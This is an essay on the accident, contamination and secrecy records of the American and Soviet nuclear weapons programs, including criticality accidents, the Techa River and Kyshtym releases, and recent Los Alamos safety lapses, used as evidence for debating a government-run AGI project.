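# Accident and safety records of state nuclear weapons programs as evidence about government-run AGI

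## State nuclear programs, their hazards and the question about AGI

A state nuclear program consists of the plants, laboratories and armed forces that a government uses to make and keep nuclear weapons. The United States began its crash program in 1942, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. Both governments worked in secret and in a hurry, with materials whose dangers their scientists only partly understood. Both had serious accidents: bursts of radiation killed workers, waste contaminated rivers and farmland, bombers crashed with nuclear weapons aboard, and warning systems gave false alarms of attack.

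People now cite this history in arguments about who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some want a government to build it, and others think a government would be the worst choice. Did secret, urgent state programs handle catastrophic technical risk better or worse than private firms did, and is the answer relevant to a government effort to build AGI?

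### The American and Soviet programs

The US Army first ran the American program, setting up the Manhattan Engineer District under Brigadier General Leslie Groves in 1942. By 1945 the laboratory at Los Alamos had designed working bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge had enriched uranium, and the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had made plutonium. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) recounts how the cost grew from an early guess of $400 million to about $2 billion. The effort was mainly factory building, with about 80 percent of the money going to Hanford and Oak Ridge and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 1947 and in the early 1950s built or enlarged plants from South Carolina to Colorado. *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Congressional Research Service 2021) traces this growth site by site. The government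 owned the main sites but hired others to run them. DuPont built and ran Hanford during the war, General Electric replaced it in 1946, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), AT&T took on the Sandia weapons laboratory in 1949 at President Truman's personal request, for no profit and no fee. These government-owned, contractor-operated sites blur the line between state and private, and the US weapons complex still depends on the arrangement.

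The Soviet state ran its nuclear program directly. It owned the sites, employed the staff and set the rules, and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, directed the work. Between 1945 and 1948 more than 40,000 prisoners and captured soldiers built the Mayak plutonium plant in the southern Urals and a closed city for its workers. Officials gave the deadline far more weight than the safety of the prisoners or the plant's operators. Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948 and supplied the plutonium for the first Soviet test in 1949. Public maps omitted the plant. During the 1950s the state added reactors at Mayak and opened more plants, including the Siberian Chemical Combine near Tomsk. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were both handling nuclear material on a scale nobody had attempted in 1945.

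### Fission, dose and waste

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it can break into two fragments and release energy, radiation and a few new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. A training guide from Idaho National Laboratory describes this chain reaction with a ratio, *k*, defined as the rate at which a system produces neutrons divided by the rate at which it loses them. The system is subcritical if *k* is below 1, and the chain dies out. It is critical if *k* is exactly 1, and the chain sustains itself, as in a working reactor. It is supercritical if *k* is above 1, and each generation of fissions is *k* times as large as the one before, so one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* generations.

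A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it varies with conditions. Water lowers it by slowing neutrons, because slow neutrons split fissile nuclei more readily. A fatal accident at Los Alamos in 1946 involved a 6.2-kilogram sphere of plutonium metal. At Mayak in 1953, by the plant's estimate, 842 grams of plutonium in 31 liters of solution was enough for a chain reaction. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), the standard catalogue of such events, gives both figures. The critical mass also depends on shape, since neutrons escape more easily from a thin container than from a squat one. Plants therefore try to keep solutions in favorable-geometry vessels, which are so narrow or flat that their contents can hardly sustain a chain reaction.

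A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation, usually without an explosion. It is called a process accident if it happens in a plant that handles nuclear material but isn't meant to produce a chain reaction. A simple mistake caused one at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964. An operator mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a very dilute one. The solution was harmless in the bottle, which was five inches across, but he poured it into a tank eighteen inches across, where it started a chain reaction. Light flashed, and about a fifth of the solution splashed onto the ceiling, the walls and the operator, who fell, got up and ran. He had already received a fatal dose. Later the plant superintendent switched off the tank's stirrer. The whirlpool in the liquid flattened, and that small change of shape apparently set off a second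 burst.

The tank was undamaged. The roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁷ fissions in the Wood River accident released about as much energy as one kilogram of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen million times as much. A bomb uses conventional explosives to drive its material together so fast that the chain reaction grows enormously before the material can fly apart. In a tank, *k* rises just above 1, the liquid heats, bubbles and spreads, and *k* drops again, often within seconds. By Idaho National Laboratory's count, 48 of the 60 criticality accidents in the catalogue caused little or no equipment damage. The 60 accidents still killed 21 people, because radiation can kill without damaging equipment.

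Doctors measure that harm in rad, the energy that radiation deposits in each unit of body mass; 100 rad make one gray, the international unit. A related unit, the rem, weights the dose by type of radiation, because neutrons do more damage per rad than X-rays, as the MSD Manuals' *Radiation Exposure and Contamination* explains. Three doses, each to the whole body within minutes, are worth remembering:

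| Dose | Usual course | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rad | Perhaps nausea within hours, then a fall in white blood cells | Nearly everyone survives |
| 500 rad | Vomiting within an hour or two, a deceptive spell of apparent health, then infection and bleeding as the bone marrow fails | Half or more die without treatment; good care saves many |
| 1,000 rad | Vomiting within minutes; the gut lining fails along with the marrow | Almost always fatal, usually within two weeks |

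The figures combine the CDC's *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a brochure for physicians, with a table in the Merck Manuals' *Effects of Whole-Body Irradiation From External Radiation or Internal Absorption*. They are approximate. The CDC puts the dose that kills half of recipients within 60 days at 250 to 500 rad, while Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003) gives about 450 rad with minimal care. The Wood River operator received around 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. The superintendent and a supervisor, who were exposed to the second burst as they were leaving, received about 60 and 100 rad.

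Criticality accidents mostly endanger the people in the room, but high-level waste can also reach people outside it. To extract plutonium, a plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates the metal chemically. This step, called reprocessing, leaves an intensely radioactive liquid full of fission fragments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, counts both this liquid and spent fuel as high-level waste in *High-level radioactive waste (HLW)*. The liquid keeps producing heat as its contents decay, so operators must cool and contain it for a very long time. A tank of it exploded at Mayak in 1957, in what became known as the Kyshtym disaster.

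### Why anyone compares this with AGI

US officials began comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project before historians had much say in the comparison. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy. She does accept that in both fields a single person can hold enormous power, whether a president with launch authority or the head of an AI company deciding to release a model. A government-run AGI project would be any AGI effort that a state directs and controls, regardless of who employs the staff. This would include a federal AI laboratory run by a company under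 contract, much as government-run nuclear programs include Hanford, which DuPont ran under contract.

The analogy with nuclear programs is weakest for the technical risk at issue, alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend and of knowing that it does. McLaughlin and colleagues found no new physics in any of the process accidents, and by the 1960s engineers were compiling tables of critical masses, so a nuclear plant could be fairly safe by staying within known limits. AI developers have no such tables, and an AGI project would have to discover its limits while it worked.

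Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists other objections to the comparison: nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, AI is digital and hard to detect, and private actors do much of the work. She replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, since finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, but the lack of a close match limits what the accident record can offer. Plutonium chemistry can't help predict how an AI model will fail, but the record may still show how officials and managers behave when they are under deadline pressure, outsiders cannot see their work, and a mistake could do great harm.

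### Five measures for an accident record

Counting accidents is a poor way to compare institutions. Of the 22 process accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe, 20 happened in plants that states owned or controlled. Only Wood River and a 1999 accident at the JCO fuel plant in Japan happened at private ones. But for most of the period, governments handled the great majority of the material, so they had more opportunities for accidents. A fair comparison would divide accidents by an exposure base, which is the amount of activity that could have produced them, measured in plant-years, weapons or tons processed. Exposure bases for secret programs are often rough or missing, and where they are missing, claims that either governments or private operators were safer deserve suspicion.

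Harm is the more obvious measure. It includes deaths, injuries, radiation doses, contaminated land and people forced from their homes. The 22 process accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. But measuring only harm would make a lucky institution look safer than it was, because a near miss, an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, counts as zero. Near misses therefore need a separate judgment of how close they came to catastrophe and what prevented it.

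Two further measures concern what outsiders could learn. The first, disclosure delay, is the time between an accident and its public acknowledgment by those responsible. The 2000 edition of the catalogue added 19 Russian accidents to the earlier list, the oldest from 1953, and for most of these its descriptions were effectively the only ones available. The second measure, outside investigation, is whether anyone independent of the operator examined the accident and could publish the findings. The catalogue is candid and technically detailed, but it only partly meets this standard because its American authors were connected with Los Alamos, where some of the accidents took place, and its Russian authors worked at the institute that oversaw the Russian plants.

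The last measure is whether the same kind of accident recurs after people have identified the cause and changed the practice. The record on criticality accidents is fairly good by this measure. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one process accident a year. After the mid-1960s the frequency fell about tenfold, which McLaughlin and colleagues attribute to safer vessels, specialist safety staff and more attention from managers. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American case to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. Some of the later drop in accidents must reflect a drop in the amount of hazardous work, though, since Hanford stopped making plutonium in the 1980s.

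### Ownership, secrecy and haste

The nuclear programs combined state ownership, secrecy and haste from the start, so it is easy to blame one for the effects of another. In Wellerstein's account of wartime Washington, Vannevar Bush, the administrator who oversaw the early work, told President Roosevelt that defending a budget request before Congress would ruin the project's secrecy. Roosevelt paid for the early research out of discretionary funds, and officials rebuffed congressmen who later tried to audit the project. Few private firms could have hidden spending on that scale. State power made the secrecy possible, and the secrecy removed a check on the state. Wellerstein blames both haste and secrecy for how little thought anyone gave to the bomb's long-term consequences, but the wartime evidence alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

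Other cases partly separate state ownership, secrecy and pressure. Wood River was a private plant with a civilian license, so a fatal process accident could happen without a state owner or a secret weapons program. It did involve similar pressure, because the plant was four months old, contaminated solvent had piled up, and a supervisor had approved a quicker way of cleaning it that the license did not cover. Los Alamos was a state laboratory, but it could evidently share its mistakes when it chose to. It circulated accounts of its early accidents with experimental assemblies to discourage repeats, and its staff issued the first edition of the accident catalogue in 1967.

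Both countries also had a cluster of accidents around 1960, as production soared, although they differed greatly in how they ran their plants and how much they disclosed. McLaughlin and colleagues report the suggestion that attention to criticality safety had not kept pace with output. This points toward haste, but the evidence is only tentative without production tonnages for each country.

Whether haste or secrecy did most of the nuclear damage matters for AGI, because companies can also rush and they keep trade secrets. If it was haste, moving AGI work into government would help only if the government slowed it down. If it was secrecy, a classified project would be a worse choice than a company required to report its accidents. Government ownership is a separate worry, because a state can exempt itself from rules it applies to others. The NRC's *High-Level Waste* states that the NRC does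 not regulate the waste from weapons reprocessing at Hanford and Savannah River. The Department of Energy, which owns those sites, generally manages it. When evidence of environmental crimes emerged at the department's Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, no other part of the government got a proper look inside until the FBI searched the plant in June 1989.

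## Production pressure and criticality accidents

Criticality accidents are good evidence about the effects of haste because investigators could often reconstruct them almost to the liter. The first happened at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, in experiments that physicists ran by hand. To find out how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, they built up a mass piece by piece and counted the neutrons coming out. They often surrounded the mass with a reflector, a material that sends escaping neutrons back in and so raises *k*.

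### Experiments by hand

Los Alamos had two warnings before anyone died in a criticality accident. In February 1945 a device called the Dragon, built to create brief bursts of fission, produced one so much larger than intended that its uranium blocks blistered and swelled. In June physicists put 35 kilograms of enriched uranium in a plastic box and ran water into the tank around it. The box leaked, and a chain reaction began before the tank was full. Nobody received a lethal dose, and the laboratory used the same uranium again three days later. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a technical history from the laboratory, nobody at the time counted either event as a criticality accident.

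On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was experimenting alone except for a security guard, stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere as a reflector. As he held the last brick over the pile, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He drew his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell into the middle. He pushed it off at once and took the pile apart, but about 10¹⁶ fissions had already occurred. McLaughlin and colleagues put his dose at 510 rem. He died 28 days later, and the laboratory banned solo work on hazardous experiments.

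Nine months later, on May 21, 1946, several people were in the room with Louis Slotin, who led the critical assembly group. His colleague Alvin Graves asked for a demonstration because he would soon be doing experiments in Slotin's absence. Slotin first thought he lacked the materials, then remembered that the room held plutonium cores for another job and offered to do it "in about two minutes." Raemer Schreiber, who was working nearby, joked that he would leave if Slotin took two minutes but stay if he took half an hour.

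Slotin used the core that had killed Daghlian. He lowered a beryllium shell over it with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. Two or three minutes after he began, the shell slipped and closed over the core. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin flipped the shell off. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

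Both fatal accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender. The 2021 history puts these accidents in the context of a war in which thousands of soldiers were dying every day, a pressure that was real in the first half of 1945. Slotin's colleagues were checking parts for the coming bomb tests at Bikini, so the laboratory was busy, but his demonstration had no deadline. Schreiber's report, written a week after the accident, points instead to familiarity with the work. Slotin had nominally followed the existing rules, and the people in the room who knew enough to object kept quiet. Schreiber recommended moving people to another job as soon as they stopped being nervous about this one. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, reprints the report and criticizes the managers more strongly, for not imposing controls that three earlier accidents had already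 shown to be necessary.

After Slotin's accident, the deputy director suspended all hand assembly until the laboratory had built a remote-control facility. The new rules required written procedures and two independent devices for stopping the reaction. Experimenters could work close to an assembly only if several unlikely, unrelated failures would have to happen at once to make it critical. They ran all other experiments from a quarter of a mile away.

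Experimenters kept making mistakes, but they survived them because they worked at a distance. In February 1957 a bare uranium sphere called Lady Godiva produced about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, twelve times as many as Daghlian's assembly, apparently because someone had moved a large mass of graphite and plastic too close to it. The uranium warped and nearly melted, but nobody received a significant dose.

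### A tank due for replacement

Chemical plant operators worked within arm's reach of their vessels, so their safety depended on the vessels never going critical. On December 30, 1958, Cecil Kelley was working in the Los Alamos plant that recovered plutonium from residues. He was looking through the sight glass of a tank one meter across when its stirrer started.

The tank normally held solutions with less than a tenth of a gram of plutonium per liter, but during a year-end inventory workers had washed plutonium-rich solids into a vessel that fed it. About 3.1 kilograms of plutonium ended up in a layer of organic solvent floating on the watery solution in Kelley's tank. The layer was 203 millimeters thick and would have gone critical at 210. When the stirrer started, it pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the middle of the layer, which became critical in about a second. Within about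 three seconds the stirring had mixed the layers and stopped the reaction. Kelley's upper body received about 12,000 rem. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) recounts that his colleagues found him outside screaming that he was burning up. He died about a day and a half later.

The laboratory already knew the tank was the wrong shape. Its criticality safety committee had reviewed the area a month earlier, and there were plans to replace the large tanks with banks of six-inch pipe. The schedule allowed another six to eight months to get and install the pipe, and managers thought the written controls, which had worked for more than seven years, would be enough until then. After Kelley's death, the laboratory kept the plant shut and had the new equipment installed in about six weeks, so the original schedule evidently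 reflected priorities more than engineering constraints.

### Wide vessels at Mayak

Before the first Soviet criticality accident, managers had chosen wide vessels for nearly all their process work to maximize production, according to McLaughlin and colleagues. Safety therefore depended on operators keeping the contents of each vessel below a mass limit. The staging area of one plutonium building at Mayak started with seven vessels, each 40 centimeters across. By March 1953, managers had added eight more in a corridor because the first seven couldn't hold all the solution.

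The rules allowed up to 500 grams of plutonium in each vessel and required three of the original seven to stay empty. According to the operating log for Sunday, March 15, three vessels were over the limit and two of those that should have been empty were in use. To make room for more incoming solution, the shift planned to move the contents of two vessels into vessel 18, in the corridor, which the log listed as empty. That would have put 624 grams in vessel 18, also over the limit.

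Vessel 18 already held 5 liters of solution that someone had moved into it before the shift began and had not recorded. After the transfer during the shift, it held 31 liters containing about 842 grams of plutonium, plus or minus about 45 grams. Investigators later worked out that about 825 grams was enough for a chain reaction. The operator beside the vessel disconnected the hose, saw the liquid foam violently and felt with his hands that the vessel was hot.

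Neither he nor his partner had any training in criticality, and the building had no criticality alarm. They sent the solution back to one of the vessels it had come from. This could have caused a second burst, but enough liquid had escaped into a glass trap to prevent one. They diluted the solution and divided it between other vessels. They then carried on with the shift without telling anyone, and accepted another 614 grams of plutonium into a single vessel.

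Two days later the operator who had handled the hose suddenly fell ill. An investigation began only then, and the investigators never found out who had moved the 5 liters. The operator had received about 1,000 rad and his partner about 100 rad. Surgeons amputated both of the operator's legs, and he lived for another 35 years.

In April 1957 a uranium building at Mayak also had no criticality alarm, and its operators had no criticality training. This time the operator followed the rules, which limited each batch to 800 grams of uranium, but a little from every batch settled as a crust inside a 100-liter vessel that was hard to inspect. Operators could start a new batch if less than 5 percent of the last one was missing, or up to 40 grams for a full batch, and nobody added up the missing amounts between cleanings. Two months earlier the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning with an acid rinse,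 partly to reduce downtime. By April 21 the vessel contained 3.06 kilograms of uranium-235.

The operator saw the filter bulge and throw out material, scooped it back in by hand and felt ill within seconds. A dose of about 3,000 rad killed the operator in twelve days. Five other people in the room received roughly 300 rad or more and suffered radiation sickness. Workers dismantled the equipment, cleaned it and reinstalled it essentially unchanged. Production resumed after a few days, with a radiation meter, revised instructions and better training.

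The accident also led the plant to measure critical masses for the kinds of vessel it used, since no directly applicable measurements were available in the Soviet Union. A small team of specialists worked behind a water-filled shield. After each experiment, they were supposed to drain the uranium solution into narrow six-liter bottles.

On January 2, 1958, their first day back after the New Year holiday, the workers filled some of the bottles, judged the rest of the solution safe, and decided to pour it out instead of filling more bottles. Three of them unbolted the tank and lifted it. Their bodies reflected neutrons into the solution, and its shape changed as the tank moved. Together these effects caused a criticality burst that threw liquid to the ceiling five meters up. All three received about 6,000 rad and died within six days. A fourth worker, standing 2.5 meters away, received about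 600 rad and later went blind. The plant ended the experiment after the accident.

By 1968 Mayak had alarms, evacuation routes and mostly safer vessels. On the evening of December 10, a sample indicated that a tank of waste solution held about 480 grams of plutonium, 80 grams over its limit. The tank also held a layer of organic solvent that should not have been there. The shift supervisor decided to remove the solvent first, so he had two operators siphon it into a glass bottle and empty the bottle into a wide 60-liter vessel. The regulations strictly prohibited both the makeshift siphon and the vessel.

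The solvent had taken up about 55 grams of plutonium per liter, far more than the watery solution below it contained. As one operator poured in a second bottleful, he saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat. He received about 700 rem and lost both legs and a hand.

The alarm sounded, and everyone reached an underground tunnel. The shift supervisor then insisted on going back. The radiation control supervisor went with him, saw the readings climb and forbade him to go further. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving, entered the room alone and apparently tried to move the vessel or pour its contents into a floor drain. This caused another burst, larger than the first. The shift supervisor received about 2,450 rem and died about a month later.

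More than one kind of pressure contributed to the Mayak accidents. Production pressure mattered most clearly in 1953, when the plant had more solution than safe places to put it, and it played a part in the shortened cleaning of 1957. The experimenters in 1958 seem to have been avoiding a tedious job. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one fatal accident, almost certainly the one in 1968, on a supervisor's anxiety to get a process back within limits before management found out. They recommend policies that encourage people to report such problems and that favor learning over punishment. A slower production schedule might have prevented the 1953 and 1957 accidents, but it probably would not have prevented the supervisor's death in 1968.

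### Why process accidents became rarer

McLaughlin and colleagues based the Soviet accounts in their joint US-Russian review on the original Russian notes and on long interviews with people who knew the accidents at first hand. Memories several decades old can be wrong, but according to *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999), hand calculations of the physics support the reported conditions, although the descriptions are too sparse for detailed modeling.

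Of the review's 22 process accidents, 13 were Soviet or Russian and seven American. Grouping them by date shows the tenfold drop in frequency after the mid-1960s:

| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain and Japan | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1958–1965 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Six of the nine people who died worked in state programs, five of them at Mayak. The other three worked at the private plants in Wood River Junction and Tokaimura.

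McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the drop in accidents partly to safer vessels, which were either narrow or contained neutron-absorbing material. Senior managers also paid for better measurements of critical mass. By 1968 the Soviet plants had replaced more than 95 percent of their wide vessels, but much of this came only after an accident at Mayak in December 1965. Mayak then took two or three years to replace about 94 percent of its process equipment.

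The new vessels probably mattered most, because they worked even when people made mistakes. Five unlogged liters would have done no harm in 1953 if vessel 18 had been narrow enough. But a narrow vessel protects workers only if it keeps its shape and they use it. At Novosibirsk in 1997, uranium collected in two tanks whose walls had apparently been bulging for years. At Tokaimura, as at Mayak in 1968, workers poured the solution into a wider vessel.

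The table alone does not prove that states learn from their accidents, because the review gives no exposure base for calculating accident rates. According to the review, plants handled much less material in the first decade than in later ones. This makes the clean record before 1953 less impressive, but it also suggests that the work did not shrink to a tenth of its former size when the accidents stopped. Some real improvement is the more likely explanation, though it is impossible to say how much.

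What happened to people once an accident had begun is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how much material the plants were handling. In April 1957 an accident at Mayak, with no alarm, killed one person in the room and made five others seriously ill. In December 1960 an operator there heard a radiation detector sounding and left to report it, which may have saved his life. In December 1965 a vessel at Mayak went critical eleven times. The staff took readings from a distance, worked out which vessel was responsible and sent people in for less than a minute at a time to stop it. Of the 27 people with recorded doses, none received more than 0.27 rem. Where people were standing was partly luck, but the alarms and the planned response were new.

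Attitudes to stopping work changed more slowly. In June 1958, an accident at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge gave five workers doses of between 298 and 461 rem. The plant was running again within three days, about as fast as Mayak in 1957. The American Nuclear Society says that plants have faced long shutdowns after such accidents only since the mid-1970s.

The Soviet Union and the United States both learned from their accidents, but slowly, and workers were harmed in the meantime. In the Soviet case, about fifteen years passed between the first accident and the near-complete replacement of the vessels. In the United States, people who ran critical experiments and knew the danger at first hand began writing safety guidance for the plants on their own initiative, starting with a guide in 1957. No process accident killed more than three people or wrecked a plant, so both countries could make improvements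 afterward. A government-run AGI project could count on the same kind of learning only if its early failures were as limited.

### Los Alamos after 2000

The good practice behind the clean American record since 1978 has not always been kept up, most clearly at Los Alamos. The laboratory's Plutonium Facility (PF-4) makes and tests pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In 2005 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons complex for the Energy Department, found that the laboratory's criticality program depended on its experts' knowledge and fell short of federal requirements.

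The University of California still ran the laboratory then. A consortium of the university and three companies soon took over, and the department offered it millions of dollars in bonuses for meeting production deadlines. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the laboratory, which had ten criticality engineers, needed more than thirty. In a written reply, a senior manager denied that an accidental criticality was "credible." The company at Tokaimura had assumed the same before its accident. In 2007 the Board's inspectors found much more plutonium in the vaults than the inventories listed, and the laboratory closed PF-4 for a month.

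In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos lined up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them. A supervisor returning from lunch told a technician to move the rods apart. The rules called for everyone to leave instead, because even a hand near the rods can reflect enough neutrons to raise the risk of a chain reaction. The Center for Public Integrity describes the incident as a near-disaster, though by its own account a chain reaction would have required a few more rods.

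The aftermath did more lasting damage because nearly all the criticality engineers quit, frustrated by sloppy work and by managers who they thought put profit ahead of safety. The Board's chairman later sent the energy secretary a staff report on criticality safety at the laboratory (Winokur, 2013). The laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors, but estimated that it needed 17. In PF-4, 110 of 419 operations with nuclear material lacked a criticality safety evaluation. Operators usually worked without written procedures. Container labels typically did not give the mass of the contents, so operators relied on an electronic database, much as the operators at Mayak had relied on their log.

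Violations were also rising, with 15 in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012. One, which the Board's staff found during their own visit, was a container in part of a glovebox where the rules did not allow nuclear material to be stored. Several workers and production managers argued that it should not count as a violation.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* recounts that Neile Miller, the acting head of the NNSA, called the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate halt. McMillan stopped the work on June 27, 2013. Parts of PF-4 stayed shut for nearly four years, and an internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day. Officials accepted this stoppage even though no accident had occurred, whereas in the 1950s both governments had restarted plants within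 days of accidents that killed or nearly killed people.

The government's follow-through was less convincing. In 2016 Los Alamos broke criticality rules three times as often as the Energy Department's 23 other nuclear sites combined, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The NNSA had threatened a fine of more than half a million dollars in 2015 and then dropped it. Its administrator, Frank Klotz, defended the agency's record by saying it had withheld more than $82 million from contractors between 2013 and 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Safety at Nuclear Sites Scrutinized*. The bonuses may well have made matters worse, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the criticality safety program was already failing federal standards when the university ran the lab. Congress itself set the deadlines, requiring Los Alamos in a law for 2015 to be able to make 20 pits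 a year by 2025 and 80 by 2027.

The pressure to produce has since grown. In April 2025 the present contractor, Triad National Security, announced that it was starting to move PF-4 to round-the-clock work for pit production, Defense Daily reported. That October the Board wrote to the energy secretary about what it saw as gaps in PF-4's safety analysis and delays in upgrading its safety systems, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Los Alamos plutonium facility safety systems need improvement, oversight board says*. *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium “Pit” Bomb Core Production Over Safety* (2025), from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, quotes the Board as attributing the delays partly to inconsistent funding. In February 2026 the NNSA approved a new safety basis for PF-4 (the analysis and controls under which it may operate).

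The incidents that followed did not involve criticality. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), workers blocked off a ventilation duct in May 2026 without telling the operations center, which found out the next day and declared a violation of the safety requirements. In June a fire broke out in a PF-4 glovebox during a furnace test with nonnuclear material. These events are weak evidence of whether the criticality program has recovered, and outsiders may find that harder to judge in future. Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) reports that the Board is concerned that its access is being denied and limited just as production at the weapons sites rises considerably and the rules change.

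## Secrecy and radioactive contamination at Mayak and Hanford

Unlike the criticality accidents, waste from the plants also harmed people outside them, who often had no idea what the plants made. At Mayak and Hanford, officials let radioactive material spread into rivers and over farmland, told the people living there little or nothing, and admitted it only decades later. The material got out largely because of haste, but secrecy was a bigger reason that people went on drinking the water and eating the food for so long.

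Physicists often measure such releases in curies, with one curie equal to 37 billion atomic decays per second. Curies are only a rough guide to harm, because radioactive elements behave differently in the body. Strontium-90 settles in bone and takes about 29 years to lose half its activity. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid and loses half every eight days.

### The Techa River and Lake Karachay

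In 1949 Mayak began discharging liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that flows out of the plant's grounds. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the total through 1956 at more than 2.7 million curies, about 98 percent of it discharged between December 1949 and November 1951. In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. They drank from the river, fished in it and grazed their cows on its banks.

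Officials began to ban use of the water in 1951, and workers dug new wells. About 7,500 people had to leave the upper river, but the evacuation took until about 1960. By then the villagers had received most of their dose, which averaged between 3.5 and 170 rem depending on the village. Restrictions on the lower river began only in 1956. In August 1960, an informant for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) saw signs at a bridge over the Techa that forbade drinking the water and called it polluted. In his account, included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, he does not report any mention of radiation on the signs. Some villages stayed, including Muslyumovo, where in the summer of 2004 the river still carried strontium-90 at six times the level at which Russian rules call for action.

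Discharges into the Techa fell after 1951 largely because Mayak began sending its more active liquid waste to Karachay, a small lake near the plant with no outlet. This spared the villages downstream but left the waste in an open lake. Karachay eventually received about 120 million curies, six times as much as the tank that exploded in 1957 had held. In the spring of 1967, after the lake had partly dried out, wind carried dust from its bed as far as 75 kilometers. Standring and colleagues estimate that about 600 curies settled on the surrounding land, while *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* gives about 5,400. The 4,800 people living closest received a small external dose, averaging 1.3 rem. The plant was still discharging waste into the lake in the 1990s, when contaminated groundwater was spreading from it by 80 to 100 meters a year.

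### The tank explosion of 1957

Mayak kept some of its most radioactive liquid in steel tanks inside concrete vaults, cooled by water flowing around them. A full tank held 70 to 80 tons. In September 1957 the temperature controls on tank 14 failed, and the tank no longer got enough cooling water. Heat from radioactive decay boiled off the liquid and left a crust of dry salts at 330 to 350°C.

Mayak extracted plutonium with nitric acid and acetates, so the crust contained nitrates, which supply oxygen, mixed with acetates, which burn. Quarry explosives made from fertilizer and fuel oil work in much the same way. The mixture exploded at about 4:20 p.m. on Sunday, September 29. The chemical explosion, which involved no nuclear chain reaction, had the force of about 70 tons of TNT and threw off a 160-ton concrete lid.

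The tank had held about 20 million curies. About 90 percent fell within five kilometers, and the wind carried the other 2 million curies northeast over the next eleven hours, in a strip about 300 kilometers long. Some 270,000 people lived where instruments could detect the fallout. The plant's specialists measured radiation up to 105 kilometers away that night, and officials approved an emergency plan on October 2, so they knew early on roughly which areas were dangerous.

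After the 1957 explosion at Mayak, Soviet officials moved about 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within 7 to 14 days, then had the houses destroyed and the livestock killed. Another 2,280 people left after about 250 days, and roughly 8,300 more left between 330 and 670 days after the explosion. Officials gave the evacuees no explanation. A regional newspaper attributed the strange glow in the sky to the northern lights.

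Food was harder to control than housing. Strontium in food had no legal limit until May 1958, and only one laboratory in the two nearest regions could test for it. In the first two years, inspectors removed just 2 or 3 percent of the local food and fodder. Police guarded a closed zone from 1958, but villagers kept grazing animals there, partly because they lacked clean pasture and partly because they had no official information about the contamination. The last evacuations did little good because the villagers had already received nearly all the dose they would ever get, and moving mostly made their lives harder.

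### How many people died

The medical evidence does not support the claim in many popular accounts that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness after the explosion. Doctors examined people from the three nearest villages in the following days and weeks, and another 2,055 villagers within ten months. Blood counts were lower than normal on average, but the doctors found no case of acute radiation sickness. The dose estimates also make so many early deaths among villagers very unlikely. Standring and colleagues give an average of 57 rem to the bone marrow in the three nearest villages. The study of teeth cites higher estimates of 65 to 130 rad from external radiation, but nearly everyone survives a dose of 100 rad.

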